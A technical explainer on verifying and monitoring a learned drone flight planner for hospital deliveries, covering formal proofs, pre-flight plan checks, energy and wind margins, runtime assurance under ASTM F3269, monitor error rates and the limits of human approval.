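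Many of the other image checks allow each pixel's brightness to change by 1/255 of its range. For a map that gives building heights from 0 to 100 metres, the equivalent change is about 40 centimetres. A proof for changes of that size could show that small surveying errors in the hospital's map never produce an illegal route. It wouldn't cover a new tower, a closed airspace zone or another city.

Proofs for small changes can also be slow. The competition included six image networks trained to be easy to verify. When the researcher who proposed them ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 checks with a limit of about 17 minutes each, 5% ran out of time, including 14% of the checks on one of the wider networks.

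Developers can prove more by reducing the number of inputs that vary. If the hospital treats its map as fixed, only the wind, the payload and a few other numbers vary. It could then list ten airspace zones that might close and run a separate proof for each of the 1,024 combinations of open and closed zones. At the ACAS Xu limit of 116 seconds each, this would take up to 33 hours on one computer. It would probably take longer in practice, because a network that reads a map would probably be larger and slower to verify than an ACAS Xu network, but the developer would need to run the proofs only once for each map and version of the network.

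The taxiing networks in the table are verified by another method, which combines the steering network with an image generator. The generator draws a camera view from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, so the combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. A developer could build a similar generator for wind patterns or city layouts. The proof would then cover only what the generator can produce, and someone would have to show that real conditions aren't very different from that.

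Planners that combine a network with a conventional search are harder to analyse as a whole, because the number of search steps varies from flight to flight. Even a system that uses one network to choose between several others was too awkward for the competition, so its proposers replaced it with a single larger network. For now, proof in a flight planner is best suited to small components with few inputs, such as the network that predicts energy use. Checking each finished plan is more practical for planners that take in a whole map.

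### What a proof leaves open

A solver can't determine whether a property is the right one to require. One of the ten Reluplex properties was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This property failed on 35 of the 36 networks. The researchers then judged the failures acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when that advice was to turn. They may well be right, but a developer who drops a requirement after a network fails it should get an independent review of that decision.

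A proof about a whole flight also depends on the model of the aircraft. One problem set in the 2026 competition tests a controller for a four-rotor drone, and two tools resolved all 80 of its checks. Those checks represent the drone with a small neural network trained to approximate how a real one moves. If the real drone responds more slowly, perhaps because of a worn motor, the proof may not apply to it. The developer should compare the model with flight data and add the largest difference found to the uncertainty in the analysis, although larger differences may exist that the data don't include.

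The network running on a drone may not calculate exactly what the solver analysed, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while computers round. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex itself for speed, and acknowledge that their safeguards don't guarantee a correct result. In the 2026 competition, the organisers had to specify the software version and processor used to check each counterexample, because a counterexample very close to a limit could be valid on one computer and invalid on another.

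As with test results, the developer can allow for differences between the analysed network and the version on the drone by proving a slightly stricter limit than the requirement. The margin needs to be at least as large as the greatest difference between the two networks' outputs.

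## Checking every plan before and during flight

A program that checks a finished plan has only one route to examine, whereas a proof about the planner's network has to cover every map and forecast the network might receive. It can follow a 12-kilometre route in 10-metre steps and compare all of the roughly 1,200 positions with the map in well under a second. The developer can write these checks as conventional code, trace each rule to a requirement and test it in the usual way.

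This advantage applies to rules that a route either satisfies or breaks. The checker would have to search for a better route to find out whether one exists, which would make it a second planner.

### The checks before take-off

The hospital's checker would test clearance from terrain and obstacles, closed airspace, operating minima, energy, separation from other flights, and access to a landing site. It would reject the plan if any of these tests failed.

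The hospital requires 30 metres of clearance from terrain and obstacles. Measuring only from the steps along the route can overstate the clearance, because a mast 30 metres to the side of the route, halfway between two steps, is 30.4 metres from each. The checker should therefore either require slightly more than 30.4 metres at every step or measure the distance to the line between steps. It must also allow for the drone straying from its route. In ASSURE's Manhattan simulations, a drone strayed up to 51 feet (about 16 metres) when the wind was 25% stronger than calculated. Allowing for that would raise the minimum clearance in the plan from 30 metres to about 46.

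To keep a drone out of closed airspace, the checker has to test the whole of each leg, because a leg can cross the corner of a zone even when both its ends are outside. If a zone closes at 14:00 and the drone is due to leave at 13:58, a headwind could keep the drone inside after the closure, so the checker should use the latest plausible exit time. It should also run again just before take-off in case a new zone has closed.

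The check on operating minima is a simple comparison, but it must handle missing data. If a missing visibility reading is stored as NaN ("not a number"), a computer treats any check of whether it is above or below a limit as false. A rule that rejects a flight when visibility is below 1,500 metres will therefore accept a flight with no reading, while a rule that accepts a flight only when visibility is at least 1,500 metres will reject it.

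#### The energy reserve

Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second through the air, uses 4% of a full charge per minute, and needs another 8% for take-off and landing. On a route of $d$ metres against a headwind of $w$ metres per second, it uses this percentage of a full charge:

$$E = 8 + \frac{4}{60}\cdot\frac{d}{20-w}$$

The drone takes off fully charged for a clinic 12 kilometres away, and the forecast headwind is 8 metres per second.

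| Headwind | Cruise time | Energy used | Left at landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s (forecast) | 16.7 min | 74.7% | 25.3% |
| 10 m/s | 20.0 min | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| 11 m/s | 22.2 min | 96.9% | 3.1% |

The plan seems to have plenty of charge to spare, but a forecast error of 3 metres per second takes it well below the 10% reserve. Each extra metre per second of wind also uses more charge than the last. An increase from 8 to 9 metres per second uses another 6.1 percentage points, and an increase from 10 to 11 uses another 8.9. The checker should therefore recalculate the flight with a stronger wind instead of adding a fixed percentage to the forecast result.

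The check should also combine errors. If the energy model's prediction can be 5% too low, that error alone would leave 21.6% at landing, and a wind error of 2 metres per second alone would leave 12.0%. Together they would leave 7.6%, so the plan fails. The hospital can estimate both errors by comparing past predictions with measurements.

In *Flight Testing of In-Time Safety Assurance Technologies for UAS Operations*, Young, Ancel and colleagues describe a NASA service that predicts a drone's battery charge at every waypoint before take-off and updates the predictions once a second in flight. An energy model used to check flight plans needs the same testing as any other safety software. The NASA service's battery model could become unstable when it received unscreened readings of electrical current, and the researchers had to add a constraint to stop some charge values from going negative.

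#### Other flights and landing sites

The operator can check separation by comparing the plan with flights others have already filed. CNA's *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025), a study for the FAA, represents each planned flight as one or more blocks of airspace with start and end times. Two plans conflict if their blocks overlap on the map at the same time, and someone must then change or cancel one of the plans.

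If the hospital reserved its whole route as one block, it would keep other aircraft out for about 17 minutes. If it split the route into ten blocks, it would reserve each for less than four minutes, including a spare minute at either end. CNA found that dividing flights this way reduced delays and conflicts. But in a headwind of 10 metres per second, the drone would arrive 3.3 minutes late, after its last block had expired. The hospital should set the length of the blocks using the same wind error as in the energy check.

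The checker must also confirm that the drone could reach a landing site from every point on the route, along a path that passes the other checks. The nearest site may not be the quickest to reach. A drone with an airspeed of 20 metres per second, flying into a headwind of 10 metres per second, would take 200 seconds to reach a site 2 kilometres ahead but only 133 seconds to reach one 4 kilometres behind.

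*Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) simulates a conventional planner that finds emergency landing paths for a small aeroplane after engine failure near Washington, D.C. The planner took an average of 2.9 seconds on a laptop when it considered only the risk from other air traffic. The paper assumes that the aircraft can reach at least one site and that the wind is steady and known. The hospital's checker could establish before take-off that a site is within reach, for winds up to a stated limit. This would help only if the drone can still fly after the failure. A drone that loses all its motors needs a parachute or a safe place to fall.

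### Runtime assurance

A plan that passed every check can become unsafe after take-off, for example when the wind strengthens. A planner that revises routes in flight will also produce new plans to check. Runtime assurance limits what a component can do while it operates, without relying on evidence that the component is correct. The main aviation standard for it is ASTM International's F3269.

The current edition is F3269-21, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which replaced a 2017 version. ASTM (2026) still listed it in May 2026. The standard calls the component without conventional assurance the "complex function" and surrounds it with four assured parts:

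| Part | Its job | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Produces the normal output | The learned planner |
| Input manager | Screens data and checks that they are consistent | Rejects missing readings and compares the forecast wind with the measured wind |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the system is heading for an unsafe state | Repeats the plan checks in flight |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one output | Selects the planner's route or the fallback |
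| Recovery function | Keeps the system safe | Flies a stored route to a landing site |

The complex function can even be a person. ASTM's example is a system on F-16 fighters that takes control from the pilot when a crash into the ground is imminent and returns it once the aircraft is clear.

The developer must work out the conditions that the whole arrangement covers:

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = D_{\text{RF}} \cap D_{\text{M}}$$

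Here $D_{\text{M}}$ contains the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect the problem, and $D_{\text{RF}}$ contains those in which at least one recovery function can deal with it. If the hospital's monitor works in winds up to 15 metres per second but its recovery function works only up to 12, the two together cover winds up to 12. The standard doesn't allow use outside this range.

The standard also recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing "chattering", or frequent switching back and forth. ASTM (2025) began drafting a separate guide because existing standards don't sufficiently address failures that arise when a drone's systems work together.

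#### Time to switch

The standard separates the limit the drone must never cross from an earlier threshold at which the fallback takes over. The gap between them depends on how long everything takes, from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery. If a drone travels over the ground at speed $v$, takes $t$ seconds to detect a problem and switch, and then slows at a rate $a$, it needs this distance to stop:

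$$s = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the hospital's drone takes 3 seconds to switch and then slows by 3 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second in still air, it needs 127 metres to stop. With a tailwind of 10 metres per second, it travels over the ground at 30 metres per second and needs 240 metres. If the drone always began to switch 150 metres from closed airspace, it would stop in time in still air but not in that tailwind.

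Much of the delay could come from calculating a new route. At 30 metres per second, a drone would fly 87 metres while waiting for a planner that took 2.9 seconds, like Tekaslan and Atkins's. F3269 requires the fallback's output to be ready when the monitor selects it, so the hospital should store a fallback for each part of the route before take-off. If the drone has time, it can then run a conventional planner to find a better route, such as one that still reaches the clinic.

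### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A plan checker examines the planner's output. Other monitors examine its inputs or internal values, to detect when the network is likely to be wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide these monitors into three kinds:

- ODD monitors check that the operating conditions are within the stated limits. The hospital's would reject a flight in a wind of 14 metres per second, because the limit is 12.
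- Out-of-distribution monitors look for inputs that differ from the training data. The hospital's might reject a cold, windy flight with a heavy payload if the training data had no such flights, although each value is within its limits.
- Out-of-model-scope monitors look for inputs on which this particular network is likely to fail, even if they resemble the training data.

The hospital's planner is easier to monitor than a camera system because its developer has already divided the eight ODD parameters into bins and counted the examples in each combination. A monitor could look up each flight's combination and reject the flight if that combination has no examples. Dario and colleagues apply their three kinds of monitor to a network that finds runways in camera images, so the hospital's developer would still have to measure how many bad plans such a monitor stops and how many good ones it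 rejects.

Another approach is to check whether outputs are physically consistent. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to locate the corners of a runway in an image and estimate its own uncertainty. A monitor then finds the aircraft position that best fits the corners, and rejects the result if the fit is too poor. The monitor clearly separated normal predictions from ones in which the researchers had moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres.

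A network's uncertainty alone is not a sufficient check, because a network can be very confident and badly wrong about unfamiliar images. A monitor that checks whether the predicted corners fit a position can also miss errors, because corners whose errors are perfectly correlated can fit a false position perfectly. Similarly, a drone planner's predicted energy use and arrival time might agree with each other because both came from the same wrong wind estimate.

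### False alarms and misses

Barrows and colleagues provide the most relevant measurements, from NASA's flight path management tests. The planner was conventional, but a learned planner would need the same kind of conflict detector. Every three seconds, the detector compared the helicopter's planned path with the shared paths of other aircraft. Over 4,529 checks, it detected 34 conflicts and missed none. Ten checks gave false alerts, or 0.92% of all alerts and 0.29% of the checks made when there was no conflict. Barrows and colleagues call the 0.92% figure the false-positive rate, but that term normally refers to the 0.29% figure.

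These results are good, but the conditions were favourable because every aircraft followed its shared path precisely. The sample is also small. Even if the 34 conflicts were independent, detecting all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the detector misses fewer than 8.4% of conflicts.

Resolving a conflict was harder than detecting one. Of 111 attempts to resolve a traffic conflict, eight produced no solution, and six of those were made within 50 seconds of the predicted loss of separation. A drone that switches late may therefore have fewer safe options. The planner resolved three of the four conflicts involving narrow flight corridors. In the fourth, the predicted location kept changing from one check to the next, which could make a drone switch back and forth repeatedly.

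Monitors that look for subtle physical faults can have far higher error rates. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) tested one that looks for damaged propeller blades:

| Damage detected | Damage missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 20.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 46.0% |
| 95% | 5% | 69.4% |

The paper describes the first setting as acceptable because a missed fault is worse than a false alarm. If these rates applied to whole flights and one flight in 1,000 had a damaged blade, the monitor would raise about 204 false alarms and 0.8 correct ones for every 1,000 flights. An operator might reasonably use such an alarm to schedule an inspection, but not to make a drone land immediately in an unfamiliar place.

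A developer can also set a limit on the miss rate and accept whatever false alarms follow. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that lets the user choose the largest share of dangerous manoeuvres it may miss. The monitor misses a manoeuvre if it gives no alert by a set time before the failure, when there is still time to respond. On 500 test trajectories, the measured miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. This kind of guarantee assumes that future flights resemble the ones used to calibrate the monitor, so it is weakest in unfamiliar conditions.

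### Does a checker justify less assurance for the network?

If a conventional checker blocks every dangerous plan, a bad plan can cause a delay but not a crash. The developer could then argue that the checker should have the assurance level the hazard requires and that the learned planner can have a lower one. F3269 supports part of this argument, because it bases the assurance of the parts around a complex function on the hazard that the function's failure would cause. But it warns against using runtime assurance to compensate for a poor design.

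The argument for checking every plan is strongest before take-off, because a drone whose plan is rejected stays safely on the ground. A drone already in flight needs a fallback if its plan is rejected, so the argument then also depends on that fallback.

It depends even more on independence. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous route on a fraction $p$ of flights, and the checker misses a fraction $q$ of the dangerous routes that come from the planner's own mistakes. If a fraction $c$ of dangerous routes comes from a fault that also misleads the checker, the chance that a flight gets a dangerous route past the checker is

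$$p\,[\,c + (1-c)\,q\,]$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 1 in 1,000 and there are no shared faults, the result is 1 in 1,000,000. If 1% of dangerous routes come from shared faults, the result rises to about 1 in 91,000, and improving the checker's code would hardly lower it.

Maps and weather data are the most likely sources of shared faults. If a new crane is missing from the map, the planner and checker will both approve a route through it. In NASA's flight test, the planner received faulty wind data, and a checker using the same data would have made the same mistakes. The hospital could use a second forecast, but both forecasts may come from the same weather model. A better check is to measure the headwind early in the flight by subtracting the drone's ground speed from its airspeed. If the headwind after 2 kilometres is 11 metres per second instead of the forecast 8, the drone can fly back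 with the wind using about 4% of a full charge.

The rules must also be complete. A checker can't reject a route through a gusty gap between buildings if none of its rules covers gusts. Whenever a pilot refuses a plan that the checker accepted, the developer should ask whether a rule is missing. The fallback also needs its own tests, including some that start from the awkward positions where a failing planner might leave the drone.

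If all these conditions hold, a lower level for the learned planner is reasonable, but meeting that level still takes work. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for level D that includes data checks, robustness tests, user trials and monitoring in service. The researchers tried parts of it on a network that identifies vehicles from the air, and found that noise and changing conditions made the network perform worse. The process combines all the evidence into one score out of 100, which could hide a serious weakness in one area behind good results elsewhere.

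### Problems that pass every check

A plan can obey every rule and still be poor. The planner might send a drone on a 12-kilometre detour to a clinic 5 kilometres away, with enough charge and no conflicts. To avoid flying a worse route than its conventional planner would choose, the hospital could run that planner as well, check both routes, and fly the one its cost function rates better. An error in the cost function could still lead it to choose the worse route.

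In flight, a series of individually safe decisions can also make the delivery impossible. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor for road vehicles that predicts the result of each command and rejects any that would be unsafe or leave the vehicle unable to complete its mission. A drone's monitor could similarly reject a detour that would leave too little charge to reach the clinic, while there is still time to choose another.

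Stricter checks also reject more flights. If the hospital allows for a wind error of 2 metres per second, its drone can fly up to 12.3 kilometres against a forecast headwind of 8 metres per second. Allowing for an error of 3 metres per second reduces this to 11.1 kilometres. The check would then reject every delivery to the clinic 12 kilometres away in that wind, which could include days when a storm has closed the road. The hospital should simulate a year of weather to see how often this would happen, before anyone is tempted to relax the check to get a delivery through.

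Sharing airspace can also lead to rejected plans. In CNA's simulations of dense traffic, cancelled plans rose by an average of 15% under a rule that favoured high-priority flights and then whoever filed first.

Fallbacks can fail when many drones need them at once. Suppose a sudden closure sends ten drones to the same landing pad, and each takes two minutes to land and clear it. Each drone's plan passed its own landing-site check, but if hovering uses 4% of a charge per minute, a 10% reserve lasts only two and a half minutes. The second drone could wait, but the third would have to wait four minutes and might have to land somewhere else. The operator should set a capacity for each pad and reserve places on it as part of the plan. Tekaslan and Atkins's planner steers an emergency landing away from busy airspace, but it plans for one aircraft at a time and uses past traffic.

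### Human approval

A dispatcher can notice things that the rules leave out, such as a school sports day under the route. Taking a few minutes to think before take-off does little harm, but in flight the dispatcher may have only seconds.

NASA's two research pilots usually had about 20 seconds to choose from up to four new routes. The researchers had set a target of at least 15 seconds, and the system met it 95% of the time. Yet one pilot said 20 seconds wasn't enough to evaluate every option and 40 probably would be. The other made similar comments, but thought five seconds would be enough if the system offered only one route. Offering one route saves time but makes it easier for pilots to accept it without thinking.

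The pilots were expecting conflicts and had no other tasks. A dispatcher supervising 20 drones would have a harder job if a storm forced all of them to replan. If the dispatcher took 40 seconds per drone, the last one would wait more than 13 minutes and use over half a charge. The monitor and fallback therefore have to keep each drone safe without waiting for approval.

Pilots also have less information than the planner. One pilot saw a route that seemed to climb towards another aircraft, which may have been about to descend. Barrows and colleagues conclude from the pilots' comments that people would have to trust the system's advice fully and would not be expected to verify it. Their approval would then add little protection against a wrong route, and a safety argument shouldn't count it as an independent check.

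Dispatchers can come to over-trust plans even when they have plenty of time to review them. If the hospital flies 100 deliveries a day and one plan in 1,000 is bad, a bad plan will appear only about once every 10 days. The hospital can measure over-trust by occasionally adding a faulty plan to the approval queue, with the drone locked on the ground, and recording how often the dispatcher rejects it. The hospital should leave the arithmetic to the checker and ask the dispatcher specific questions, such as whether any event today will put people under the route.
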